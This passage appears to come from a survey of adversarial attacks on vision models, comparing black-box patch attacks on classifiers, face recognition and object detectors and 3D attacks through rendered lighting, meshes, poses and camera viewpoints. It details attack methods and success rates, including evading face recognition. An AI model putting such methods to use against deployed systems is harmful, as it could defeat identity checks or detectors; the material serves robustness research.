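Because the agent chooses the position before the texture, it can learn to use different textures in different places. If one patch is not enough, the attack trains a new agent to add another and leaves the earlier patches where they are.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy without an attack was 72.8%. The rectangles vary in size, and their reward includes a penalty for area.

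| Attack | Accuracy | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, grey rectangles | 0.4% | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, grey rectangles | 0.0% | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| Reinforcement learning, coloured rectangles | 0.0% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Reinforcement learning, up to 4 textured patches | 0.3% | 5.06% | 1,137 |
| Reinforcement learning, up to 8 smaller textured patches | 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 |

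With grey rectangles, reinforcement learning covered about a third of the area that random sampling did, but used almost as many queries. The large saving in queries came with the textured patches. Part of that saving may be due to when each search stops, because the textured attack stops adding patches once it succeeds, while the rectangle search can continue in order to reduce its area penalty.

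Textures mattered even more in targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives a particular wrong label. With up to 50,000 queries, coloured rectangles succeeded on 25.9% of images and textured patches on 97.6% to 100%, depending on patch size. Yang and colleagues explain that plain patches can remove information from an image but cannot add the features of another class.

They also attacked a ResNet-152 classifier designed to resist small pixel changes. White-box PGD on the pixels left it with 45.5% accuracy after 100 steps. Coloured rectangles reduced its accuracy from 61.6% to zero while covering 0.48% of the image on average.

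### Colours from surrogate gradients

In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) get the patch's colours from the gradients of surrogate models. They mainly attack face recognition models, where they first tested how closely the patch's location and content depend on each other.

On 1,000 face photographs, patches optimised near an eye or eyebrow tended to look like a distorted version of that feature. When the same patches were tried in other positions with their colours fixed, the successful positions were concentrated around the original one. In a later test, shifting finished patches by five pixels reduced the success rate from about 97% to 79% on the face classifier FaceNet and from 72% to 53% on ArcFace50. A shift of two pixels made almost no difference.

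The attack therefore creates new colours for every location it tests. It takes 150 gradient steps with momentum to minimise the true identity's score on a weighted combination of surrogate models. It uses the target model's scores only to choose the location, surrogate weights and step size. With three surrogates, this means searching over six numbers instead of the 2,250 colour values in a 25 × 30 patch.

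One neural network produces the probabilities for all these choices. It outputs a map of the image for each surrogate. Averaging the maps gives the probability of each location, and the mean of each map sets that surrogate's weight. Another layer sets the step size to one of 20 values between 0.01 and 0.2. The attack sets the probability of forbidden locations, such as the eyes and mouth, to zero, which is easy because the distribution is discrete.

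The network starts from random weights for every photograph. Each update samples five sets of choices, creates a patch from each, queries the target with each patch, and makes high-reward choices more likely. The limit is 50 updates, or 250 queries.

The next table gives success rates for untargeted attacks, with the average number of queries in brackets. The location search is Rao and colleagues' method with estimated gradients instead of exact ones.

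| Attack | FaceNet | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed location, estimated gradients | 65.8% (1,972) | 41.6% (2,161) | 43.5% (2,434) |
| Alternating location search | 76.8% (1,105) | 61.6% (1,475) | 55.1% (2,117) |
| PatchAttack | 94.5% (1,204) | 65.4% (1,566) | 61.4% (1,632) |
| Wei and colleagues | 96.7% (11) | 72.1% (27) | 62.5% (23) |

Wei and colleagues attribute their lead over the alternating search to optimising location and colours simultaneously. However, the alternating search had no surrogate models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of simultaneous optimisation. A direct test would give both methods the same surrogates.

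The low query counts also suggest that the attacks succeeded mainly because of the surrogates. Successful attacks on FaceNet took 11 queries on average, and each update used five, so a typical one had updated its randomly initialised network only about twice. Drawing the six numbers at random might work nearly as well. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. Against ArcFace50, the attack succeeded on 60.5% of photographs with CosFace50 as the only surrogate, but on 16.9% with FaceNet.

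An attack that makes few queries can still require a lot of computation. Each query follows 150 gradient steps on three surrogates, so 11 queries require about 5,000 forward and backward passes on the attacker's own models.

Zeroth-order refinement can also improve on the result from surrogate gradients. Targeted attacks on FaceNet using surrogate gradients succeeded 72.8% of the time, with an average of 27 queries. Keeping the location and refining the colours with a zeroth-order method raised the success rate to 87.4% but increased the average to 1,311 queries. When the zeroth-order method started from random colours, the success rate was only 50.5%.

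Adversarial training on another attack's patches did little to stop this one. Wei and colleagues retrained the face classifiers on patches from GDPA, the location generator described earlier. GDPA's success rate on FaceNet then fell from 100% to 51.5%, but their attack's fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. They point out that GDPA usually covers the eyes, nose or mouth, while their attack has to avoid those areas. Training on patches in some locations may therefore offer little protection against patches placed elsewhere.

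### Evolved circles and a location that can get worse

*CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) uses no surrogate. It draws a patch as 100 overlapping, semi-transparent circles, each defined by seven numbers for its centre, radius, colour and transparency. A 40 × 40 patch then needs 700 values instead of 4,800.

The attack starts with random circles at a random location. It adds Gaussian noise to the circles for four queries in a row, keeping each new version if it is better. The fifth query tests the current patch at a new random location. Once the patch fools the classifier, the search selects for versions that look more like the image underneath.

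The location step uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse location. If a move would increase the loss that the attack is trying to minimise by d, the acceptance probability is

exp(−d/T), with T = 300/k

where k is the number of the current iteration. For d = 0.1, the probability is about 97% at iteration 100, 72% at iteration 1,000 and 4% at iteration 10,000. The patch thus moves almost freely at first and later accepts few worse locations.

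In the seven-pixel row, alternation got stuck with a white pixel at position 7 because moving it to position 6 lowers the gain by 6. At T = 3, annealing accepts that move with probability exp(−2), about 14%, and the next content steps can then turn the pixel black and reach the joint optimum. At T = 0.3, the probability is about two in a billion.

The table gives each classifier's accuracy, after 10,000 queries, on images it originally labelled correctly. Patch-RS is a random search that also alternates between location and colours. The last two classifiers had adversarial training.

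| Classifier | CamoPatch | Patch-RS | PatchAttack | Alternating location search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 9.7% | 6.8% | 47.1% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 15.9% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.0% | 19.0% | 38.1% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 6.0% | 12.0% | 34.8% | 48.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2, adversarially trained | 13.0% | 14.4% | 51.7% | 38.9% |

The alternating search is again Rao and colleagues' method with estimated gradients. If each estimate takes 50 samples, 10,000 queries allow at most 200 colour steps, which probably explains much of the search's poor result.

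Williams and Li also tested a search that accepts only better locations in place of annealing. Success stayed at about 90% on the ordinary VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but fell from 87% to 83% and from 94% to 90% on the two adversarially trained classifiers. One possible reason is that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable at many locations, so a patch can succeed without finding the best one. Rao and colleagues' maps showed that ordinary classifiers were vulnerable at more locations than adversarially trained ones, although the latter had been trained on patches.

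Changing how often the attack moved the patch had a similar effect. VGG-16's accuracy under attack was 12.9% when the attack alternated one colour query with one location query, and 9.6% when it made four colour queries per location query.

### Several irregular patches

*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) optimises the number, shape, location and content of several patches together. In the first of two phases, differential evolution searches over masks and colours jointly, using a compressed description to limit the number of values. An aggregation step merges small regions into contiguous patches with irregular outlines. In the second phase, an evolutionary strategy refines the content.

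Each candidate in the first phase has its own mask and colours, so a new location does not have to succeed with colours made for another. The compression limits how good those colours can be at that stage, so the search may still reject a mask that would have done well after refinement.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces IMPACT's published success rates. The table gives the rates for untargeted attacks with up to 10,000 queries. Each cell shows the success rate with 1% of the image covered, followed by the rate with 2% covered.

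| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 90.0% / 96.4% | 94.6% / 95.2% | 88.4% / 95.0% |
| Patch-RS | 88.2% / 93.6% | 92.4% / 94.4% | 86.2% / 91.8% |
| PatchAttack | 51.0% / 57.0% | 56.2% / 59.8% | 48.4% / 55.2% |

IMPACT led Patch-RS by only 0.8 to 3.2 points. In targeted attacks with 2% coverage, its lead was much larger on ResNet-50 (57.8% against 20.0%) and ViT-B/16 (48.2% against 17.8%), but not on VGG-16 (35.4% against 30.8%). Optimising shape and content together may help more when the patch has to imitate a particular class than when it only has to disrupt the correct label.

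IMPACT's search needs far more computation between queries than Patch-RS. When Gupta and colleagues reran both attacks on ResNet-50 with the same images and hardware, IMPACT took 22.53 seconds per image and Patch-RS took 0.77. IMPACT had a success rate of 95.8% and averaged 839 queries, compared with 92.4% and 1,557 for Patch-RS. The extra computation would matter less if each query were slow.

Their own attack, STROKE, succeeded on 98.4% of the images in 0.22 seconds each, with an average of 796 queries. It covers the image with thin rectangles, drawing a new position, angle and colour together for each trial. At each step it tries 25 rectangles and adds the best one, until it reaches the coverage threshold. It then removes the rectangles one at a time and tries 25 replacements for each.

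Sampling location and colour together also works well in the seven-pixel row. With seven positions and two colours, 25 random trials have an 84% chance of including the best combination. This is practical because a plain rectangle has few parameters. Randomly sampling 4,800 colour values would almost never produce a good patch.

STROKE's lead is less certain than the matched reruns suggest. Its threshold applies to average coverage across a batch of images, so the rectangles on a single image can cover more than 2% of it.

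### A bandit that chooses the location

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack on models that find and label objects in an image. PatchBandit tries to suppress the class that the detector reports with the highest confidence. It treats patch placement as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and must balance trying new options against using the best one so far.

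PatchBandit divides the possible locations into a grid. Four features describe each cell, including its closeness to an object, the texture of the image there and whether it touches the border. A linear model predicts the reward from these features. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of weights for the linear model, given the rewards so far, and chooses the cell with the highest predicted reward.
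2. NES updates the patch's pixels, with the fall in the detector's confidence as the reward for each sample.
3. The best of these rewards updates the linear model.
4. If the reward has not improved for a set number of iterations, the attack enlarges the patch and builds a new grid.

Thompson sampling can choose an option with a lower estimated reward when that estimate is uncertain. Suppose one cell has an estimated reward of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the draws are independent, the second cell's draw is higher about 31% of the time.

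MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the class's confidence falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less on the unaltered camera view. They call this strict suppression. The table compares the main version of the method with three variants and gives the published median query counts.

| Version | YOLOv5 | Queries | Faster R-CNN | Queries | YOLOS | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
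| Main version | 77.5% | 1,079 | 89.7% | 177 | 59.1% | 290 |
| No context features | 78.9% | 1,013 | 89.6% | 353 | 61.3% | 283 |
| Faster growth | 77.7% | 529 | 90.0% | 155 | 60.8% | 47.5 |
| Large fixed-size patch | 71.1% | 133 | 79.6% | 111 | 55.4% | 35 |

Removing the context features did not noticeably lower success on any detector, but it doubled the median number of queries on Faster R-CNN, so the features may help there. The paper's table also labels this variant "ε-greedy", a simpler rule that usually picks the best option so far and occasionally a random one. If the variant changed the selection rule as well, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features. No variant in the table uses purely random placement, so it is unclear how much the bandit itself contributes.

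Patch size had a much clearer effect. On YOLOv5, a fixed patch 160 pixels wide succeeded on 71.1% of images, compared with 48.2% for one 80 pixels wide. The 160-pixel patch covered 14.79% of the image, while the main version's median patch covered 8.32% on YOLOv5 and 0.92% on Faster R-CNN.

The published query counts conflict. For YOLOv5, the median is 49 queries in the text but 1,079 in the main results table. A second table repeats the 49 and lists 8 for Faster R-CNN, where the main table has 177. The smaller numbers are probably iteration counts, because 49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 and 8 × 22 + 1 = 177, which would mean 22 queries per iteration and one for the original image.

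The YOLOS counts do not fit this pattern, and both tables give 290 for the main version. If that number also counts iterations, the median would be about 6,400 queries, and YOLOS would be the hardest of the three detectors by query count as well as by success rate.

The discrepancy affects the paper's claim that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier attack that used about 110,000. If PatchBandit needs 1,079 queries, the reduction is about a hundredfold. The earlier attack also produced a single patch for many images, so the two query counts are for different tasks.

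The bandit has two other weaknesses. It gives old and new rewards equal weight, although the patch's pixels improve during the search, so a mediocre cell tested late can look better than a good one tested early. One of its features uses the nearest ground-truth object box, which an attacker with score-only access would have to replace with the detector's own boxes.

### Which colours judge a location

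Computing the best-content loss φ(ℓ) for each location would take too many queries. The attacks therefore approximate it in different ways, each based on its own assumption about how location and content depend on each other.

| Attack | Colours used to test a location | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack | A texture chosen after the position | A dictionary contains a good texture for each location |
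| Wei and colleagues | Colours optimised there on surrogates | The surrogates respond like the target |
| CamoPatch | The current circles | Colours often work elsewhere, and annealing can correct some errors |
| IMPACT, first phase | Colours stored with each mask | Compressed colours are enough to compare masks |
| PatchBandit | The current pixels with random changes | Similar places give similar rewards |

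Wei and colleagues' score comes closest to φ if the surrogates are good. In the seven-pixel row, a search using a surrogate with the correct weight at pixel 6 would choose black and find the joint optimum. If the surrogate's weight there were +8, the search would choose white, and the gain on the target model would be −4.

CamoPatch and PatchBandit test a location with colours developed elsewhere, so they can underestimate how well that location could work. The face experiments suggest that this is a serious problem when the model relies on particular features being in particular places. It may be less serious for ordinary photographs, where ASD's results suggested that the same colours often work at several locations.

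Li, He and colleagues (2026) also optimise position and colour together, with a single fitness function, to attack models that combine visible and infrared images. If a model returns only a label, the attacker has even less information for comparing colours. Williams and Li describe an attack for this case that pastes in part of an image of the target class and uses differential evolution to adjust only the patch's coordinates.

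### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

PatchAttack's results on ResNet-50 show how much a success rate depends on the test. The figures below are for untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs. The first is calculated from the drop in accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%.

| Source of the result | Area allowed | Query limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack's own test | 16%, in up to 8 patches | 10,000 | 99.6% |
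| Williams and Li | 3.2% | 10,000 | 61.0% |
| IMPACT's comparison | 2% | 10,000 | 57.0% |
| IMPACT's comparison | 1% | 10,000 | 51.0% |
| IMPACT's comparison | 1% | 5,000 | 38.0% |

In PatchAttack's own test, the average patch area was 3.1%, about the same as the limit in Williams and Li's test. But the attack could add more patches to difficult images, up to 16% of the area, so an average area is a poor measure of how strict a limit was.

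Researchers also average query counts differently. Wei and colleagues include only successful attacks, while Gupta and colleagues also include failures, counting each at the query limit. If an attack succeeds on half the images after 100 queries each and reaches a limit of 10,000 on the rest, its average is 100 by the first method and 5,050 by the second.

The tasks also differ. PatchBandit has to push a detector's confidence below a threshold, whereas the attacks on classifiers only need another label to score higher. Wei and colleagues attack face recognition systems, which compare a photograph with thousands of known identities, and they do not let the patch cover the most informative parts of the face. Their attack also has surrogate models, which the others lack.

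Even similar tests can give different success rates for the same attack. Against ResNet-50, Patch-RS succeeded on 84.1% of images in Williams and Li's test, with a patch covering 3.2% of the image, but on 93.6% in IMPACT's comparison, with a patch covering only 2%. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 6.4 points between CamoPatch's 90.0% in the first test and IMPACT's 96.4% in the second. Compared with Patch-RS in the same test, CamoPatch was 5.9 points ahead and IMPACT was 2.8 points ahead.

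## Attacks on 3D scenes: which parameters follow gradients

In a 3D scene, even an attacker with full access to the model may lack useful gradients for some parameters because of the renderer. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers mostly used gradients for textures, lighting and mesh vertices, and searched over object poses and camera positions using loss values alone. Gradient quality was one reason for this split, but memory, rendering speed and the number of parameters also mattered.

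### Texture

Changing a texture's colours leaves every outline where it is, so ordinary backpropagation through a renderer gives a reliable gradient. Nder and Hedna (2025), in *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems*, rely on this in the cargo-trailer attack mentioned in the first section. Their patch is meant to make a classifier misjudge how full a truck trailer is. Each step of the optimisation works as follows:

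1. It picks a simulated trailer at random and casts rays from the camera to find visible points on the trailer's inner surfaces and cargo.
2. It drops points on surfaces that are too small or that the camera sees at too flat an angle, and places the patch at one of the remaining points.
3. It renders the scene in Mitsuba 3 and takes a gradient step on the texture.

The patch made empty trailers look full in 84.94% of cases and full trailers look empty in 30.32%. Because the placement is random, both figures are averages over placements, and the worst case is unknown. The attack does not search for the best location, though the visible points from the first step would be good candidates.

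### Lighting and material

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) describes the light around an object with 49 numbers per colour channel. Each number sets the strength of one spherical harmonic, a smooth pattern on a sphere. The renderer assumes matte surfaces and distant lights, and draws no shadows. The brightness of a surface point is then a weighted sum of the 49 numbers, so its derivative with respect to each number is that number's weight.

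The attack by Liu and colleagues changes the lighting parameters by gradient descent until the classifier gives a wrong label. It also worked on a daylight model with only three parameters, which describe the sun's direction and the haziness of the air, but adversarial lighting was harder to find with that model.

An earlier experiment also found that attacks with few parameters are weaker. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, used a differentiable renderer to attack images of 3D objects through three groups of parameters: the material, the illumination and the surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each pixel). The table gives success rates on 233 images after at most 120 gradient steps. No pixel could change by more than 18 brightness levels out of 255.

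| What the attack changes | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel colours | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Illumination | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Normals, illumination and material | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The attack had gradients for the parameters in every row, so the availability of gradients alone does not explain the differences. Zeng and colleagues note that a normal affects the image only locally, while illumination and material change many pixels at once. At 448 × 448 pixels, the normals also provide about 400,000 separate values to adjust. The limit on pixel changes probably restricts the global parameters more, since a lighting change large enough to affect one region may exceed the limit in another.

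Adversarially lit images were useful as training data. Liu and colleagues added 100 rendered images to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested the resulting classifiers on 500 real photographs of oranges under projected light. Average accuracy was 4.6% without the extra images, 40.4% with randomly lit ones and 65.8% with adversarially lit ones. Accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set stayed at about 77%. The photographs show only one kind of object, so the gain may not carry over to other objects.

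### From the classifier's loss to a mesh vertex

A mesh describes a surface as triangles joined at their corners, the vertices. To move the vertices, Liu and colleagues use the chain rule

V ← V − γ · ∂C/∂I · ∂I/∂N · ∂N/∂V

where V holds the vertex positions, N the normals of the triangles, I the image, and γ is the step size. C is a cost that falls as the classifier becomes less confident in the true label. The three derivatives are:

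- ∂C/∂I, how the cost changes with each pixel, which comes from backpropagation through the classifier
- ∂I/∂N, how the shading changes as a triangle turns towards or away from the light
- ∂N/∂V, how a triangle turns when one of its corners moves

For a triangle with unit normal n and a corner v, the last derivative is

∂n/∂v = h nᵀ / ‖h‖²

where h is the shortest vector from the corner to the opposite edge. (Liu and colleagues describe h as pointing the other way, which would reverse the sign.) Moving the corner within the triangle's own plane has no effect on n. Lifting it out of the plane by a small distance d tilts the triangle by about d/‖h‖ radians.

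Small triangles tilt noticeably when a corner moves even slightly. Lifting a corner by 0.002 tilts a triangle of height 0.02 by 0.1 radians, or almost 6°. If a single distant lamp lights the surface at 45°, this tilt changes the triangle's brightness by about 10%. The same lift would tilt a triangle ten times as high by only 0.6°. Liu and colleagues subdivide their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices before the attack, which gives the search more parameters and makes the triangles easier to tilt.

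The chain rule leaves out the movement of edges. In this renderer, the image is the product of two quantities, the surface colour ρ visible at each pixel and the light F that falls on it. The full derivative is

∂I/∂V = (∂ρ/∂V) · F + ρ · (∂F/∂N) · (∂N/∂V)

Liu and colleagues set the first term to zero because each triangle has a single colour. This is correct inside a triangle, but the visible colour also changes when the object's outline crosses a pixel, when one part of the object starts to hide another, or when the border between two differently coloured triangles moves. These changes make up the boundary term. Shadow edges are also missing because the renderer has no shadows.

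They argue that visibility changes do not matter for infinitesimal perturbations. That is true for a single point away from an edge, but not for a pixel's average, as the one-pixel example showed.

Without visibility derivatives, this chain rule gives a derivative of exactly zero for sliding an object sideways, because none of its triangles turn. Rotating the object does change the normals, but the derivative still omits the effect of the moving outline. Liu and colleagues list visibility derivatives as future work that could create "adversarial poses".

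### Why vertex attacks succeed anyway

In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) perturbed vertices and textures using gradients from Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which approximates the effect of moving edges. They used objects from seven classes, each under 72 fixed combinations of camera and lighting for which the classifiers gave the correct label. For every image, the attack tried to produce each of the other six labels.

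Changing only the shape succeeded in every case against the classifier DenseNet. Against Inception-v3, it succeeded in 99.8% of cases on average and in 98.6% with only the hardest target label for each image. Texture attacks succeeded about as often. The changes were hard to see, and people who viewed the altered objects for two seconds still chose the correct one of two labels in 99.29% of trials.

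The largest vertex movements were in sharply curved regions near the camera. Xiao and colleagues explain that movement there changes the normals, and therefore the shading, the most. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) similarly describes the tiny shape changes in Liu and colleagues' method as effectively similar to changes in texture. These attacks probably succeed because they change the surface's shading, for which the gradient is reliable.

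Such a pattern of shading works from only a few viewing directions. Liu and colleagues optimised lighting or shape for some camera views and tested the result on other views of the same object. Lighting optimised for one view succeeded on 29.4% of the others, and lighting optimised for five views on 64.2%. For shape, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%.

Xiao and colleagues' attacks succeeded more often with more views and a narrower camera arc. Meshes optimised for 15 views fooled the classifier on 79% of new views when the camera stayed within a 15° arc, and on 48% when it moved through a 60° arc. With five views, the rates were 67% and 28%.

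### Object pose

Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways to search for an object pose that makes Inception-v3 give a particular wrong label. A pose consists of three numbers for position and three for rotation. They tested 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street items, on a plain background. For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that random poses had produced most often.

All three searches started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps. The first kept trying random poses, the second estimated the gradient by finite differences in an ordinary renderer, and the third used gradients from Neural 3D Mesh Renderer. The table gives medians over all object-target pairs.

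| Search | Trials that reached the target label | Highest confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random poses | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Renderer gradients | 32% | 0.22 |

The low score for renderer gradients suggests they work less well, but Alcorn and colleagues warn that it is not directly comparable with the other two scores. The two renderers differed in lighting and in how finely they divided the meshes, so a label reachable in one may not have been reachable in the other. In preliminary tests with only the differentiable renderer, finite differences were again more stable and effective than its gradients, but the paper gives no figures.

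Finite differences also had the advantage of many more renders than the random search. The finite-difference search represented each angle by its sine and cosine, which gave nine parameters, and it needed two renders per parameter, or 18 per step. Over 100 steps that is 1,800 renders, while the random search tried only 100 further poses. It is unknown whether finite differences would still do better with equal numbers of renders. The extra renders were practical because the ordinary renderer was several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one.

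An attacker who will accept any wrong label hardly needs to search for a pose. Alcorn and colleagues let objects turn upside down and move far from the camera, and Inception-v3 recognised the median object in only 3.09% of random poses. High error rates on random poses also make their transfer rates less informative. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses.

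Training on misclassified poses reduced AlexNet's error on random poses of the same 30 objects to 6.7%. On seven objects left out of training, error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so the network had mostly learned the particular objects it was trained on.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked scenes rendered in Blender, which is not differentiable. They used finite differences to estimate derivatives for 14 parameters covering the object's position, rotation and colour and the lighting. Only 14 of 102 attacks succeeded against AlexNet and 6 of 102 against ResNet-34, whereas the combined attack with the differentiable renderer succeeded about 94% of the time.

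The two experiments changed different parameters on different images, so that contrast does not measure the value of renderer gradients. The differentiable attack could adjust hundreds of thousands of values, while the Blender attack could adjust 14. The Blender attack also used a very small finite-difference step of 0.0001, so rendering noise might have dominated its estimates, although Alcorn and colleagues succeeded with a step of 0.001.

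### Camera viewpoint

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) represents each object as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network trained on images of the object that gives the colour and density at every point in space. The renderer is differentiable, but backpropagating through one 400 × 400 image would take more than 300 gigabytes of GPU memory. *ViewFool* therefore uses NES, which needs only the loss of each rendered image.

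Gradients could still be computed within the memory limit. The derivative of the loss with respect to the camera is a sum over pixels, so a program could render the image once, compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, and then backpropagate through small batches of pixels. This would take longer but need much less memory. The choice of NES here is therefore little evidence that NeRF gradients are misleading.

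The attack searches over three camera angles and three shifts. It fits a Gaussian over these six parameters, with an entropy term in the objective. Each of the 100 iterations uses 50 samples, for a total of 5,000 renders per object. Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 100 synthetic objects. The table gives success rates for images from random draws and from the centre of the final distribution. The last column uses the original 3D model instead of its NeRF copy.

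| Classifier and search | Random draws, NeRF | Centre, NeRF | Centre, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random viewpoints | 54.0% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, no entropy term | 92.0% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50, entropy term | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, random viewpoints | 47.5% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16, no entropy term | 85.0% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16, entropy term | 82.1% | 92% | 88% |

The random baseline understates how well random search would do. Its 54.0% is the average failure rate over 100 random viewpoints per object, while a random search would keep the worst of the 100. Since more than half of all random viewpoints fool ResNet-50, the worst of 100 would probably succeed on most objects. The comparison shows that NES finds regions with many failures, which is useful for generating training data, but it doesn't show that NES finds single failures more efficiently than guessing.

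The entropy term widened those regions and only slightly reduced the success rate of random draws. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the camera's horizontal angle rose from 4.6° to 21.6°, while the success rate fell by about three percentage points.

Dong and colleagues used the ResNet-50 distributions to build ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 images. None of 40 classifiers exceeded 50% accuracy on it, although most scored between 70% and 80% on natural viewpoints. Adversarial training on small pixel changes did not help much. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) instead trains classifiers on adversarial viewpoints. Its extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, draws those viewpoints from the mixture of Gaussians described earlier and reports a significant gain in robustness.

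Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used CMA-ES to search over camera and lighting parameters. Their attack, CMA-Search, uses no derivatives, although co-author Tzu-Mao Li had developed edge sampling. They argue that gradient methods are inefficient at finding errors within the training distribution when there are few parameters, citing earlier work on artificial data in which PGD worked only above 60 dimensions.

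CMA-Search starts from a correctly classified view and looks for an error nearby, staying within the range of cameras and lights in the training data. It found one in 71% of cases by changing the camera's position by 1.83% on average, and in 42% of cases by changing the lighting by 6.52%. Even without an attack, the classifiers' accuracy on new random views of the training objects ranged from only 58% to 82%, so errors close to correct views are not surprising.

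Madan and colleagues also tried retraining, using artificial data with 100 dimensions. They added 20,000 adversarial points to 100,000 ordinary ones, but the attack still succeeded every time. They added adversarial data only once, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues generated new attacks throughout training and made their traffic-sign classifiers much more robust.

### Changing appearance and pose together

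Zeng and colleagues' Blender attack is a small joint search over an object's colour and pose. For one image, Zeng and colleagues applied the resulting changes separately and together. Rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to the colour change caused a 26% drop, apparently in the classifier's confidence in the true class. A search that evaluated the rotation with the original colour would have rejected it, an error that the best-content loss φ avoids.

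The problem should be worse for detailed shapes and textures. Shapes that Liu and colleagues optimised for one view almost never worked from others, so a joint attack would have to re-optimise the shape at each candidate camera position. Lighting transferred much better between views, so it might need less re-optimisation.

None of the attacks in this section optimises a detailed texture and a pose together. Xiao and colleagues fix the camera, Nder and Hedna draw the placement at random, and Dong and colleagues leave the object unchanged. ASD comes closest, but its traffic-sign test varies only the camera, the lighting and the sign's shininess.

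Gaussian splatting, a newer way to represent scenes, could make such a search easier. It builds a scene from many semi-transparent blobs that fade gradually at their edges, so the image has a derivative with respect to camera position without a separate boundary term. That derivative would still be local, so the search would need several starting points. The 2025 version of *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, notes that adversarial research has barely considered the use of NeRF and Gaussian splatting in robots and drones.

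### Moving an attack to another renderer

An attack that exploits the quirks of one renderer may fail in another. Xiao and colleagues re-rendered their adversarial meshes with the same camera and lighting settings in Mitsuba, which simulates light more accurately. The success rate fell from nearly 100% to 59.8% on DenseNet and 60.9% on Inception-v3, counting any wrong label as a success. The meshes rarely produced the intended label. These rates may overstate the transfer, because changing the renderer could also cause some errors on unaltered meshes.

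When the attacker does not know the second renderer's camera and lighting, Xiao and colleagues first estimate them from an image. They fit the camera by matching the object's outline and the lights by matching its brightness, then vary both slightly while optimising the mesh. They demonstrate this on one classifier and one object detector, so the success rate is unknown.

Adversarial viewpoints transferred better. In Dong and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, success fell from 98% on the NeRF copy to 91% on the original 3D model with the entropy term, and from 96% to 87% without it. This fits the idea that a viewpoint depends less on fine detail when nearby viewpoints also cause failures. The entropy term's advantage was less clear when the camera could shift but not rotate. Success then fell from 67% to 46% with the term and from 60% to 44% without it.

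The difference between meshes and viewpoints is partly due to how common failures are. Many random viewpoints fool these classifiers, so an adversarial viewpoint can still work when the rendering changes slightly. An adversarial mesh depends on delicate shading, which a more accurate simulation of light is likely to change.

As a further check on poses, Alcorn and colleagues used 3D models to recreate 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, 98.3% of the renders also fooled the classifier. It recognised about 45% of the renders based on ordinary-looking photographs, so its errors on those photographs often depended on something other than pose.

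Nder and Hedna compared their patches with ones optimised by a simpler method, which pastes the patch into a finished image with the correct perspective but without shadows or occlusion. The simpler patches made empty trailers look full in 26.51% of cases, compared with 84.94% for Nder and Hedna's patches, and full trailers look empty in 10.11%, compared with 30.32%. The paper does not state whether the tests of the simpler patches used rendered scenes or pasted images. If they used rendered scenes, the gap shows how much less often an attack can succeed when its renderer leaves out realistic lighting.

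### Limits on plausible poses and shapes

Each attack restricts its search so that people can still recognise the object, and the kind of restriction affects which parameters are useful. Zeng and colleagues limit how much the image can change, which makes pose less useful. Moving a white object by one pixel against a black background changes the pixels along its outline by up to 255 levels, far above their limit of 18, although a person would hardly notice. Their Blender attack replaces the hard limit with a penalty, but the penalty still discourages movement and probably contributed to the attack's low success rate.

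Xiao and colleagues instead penalise differences in movement between neighbouring vertices:

Σ ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

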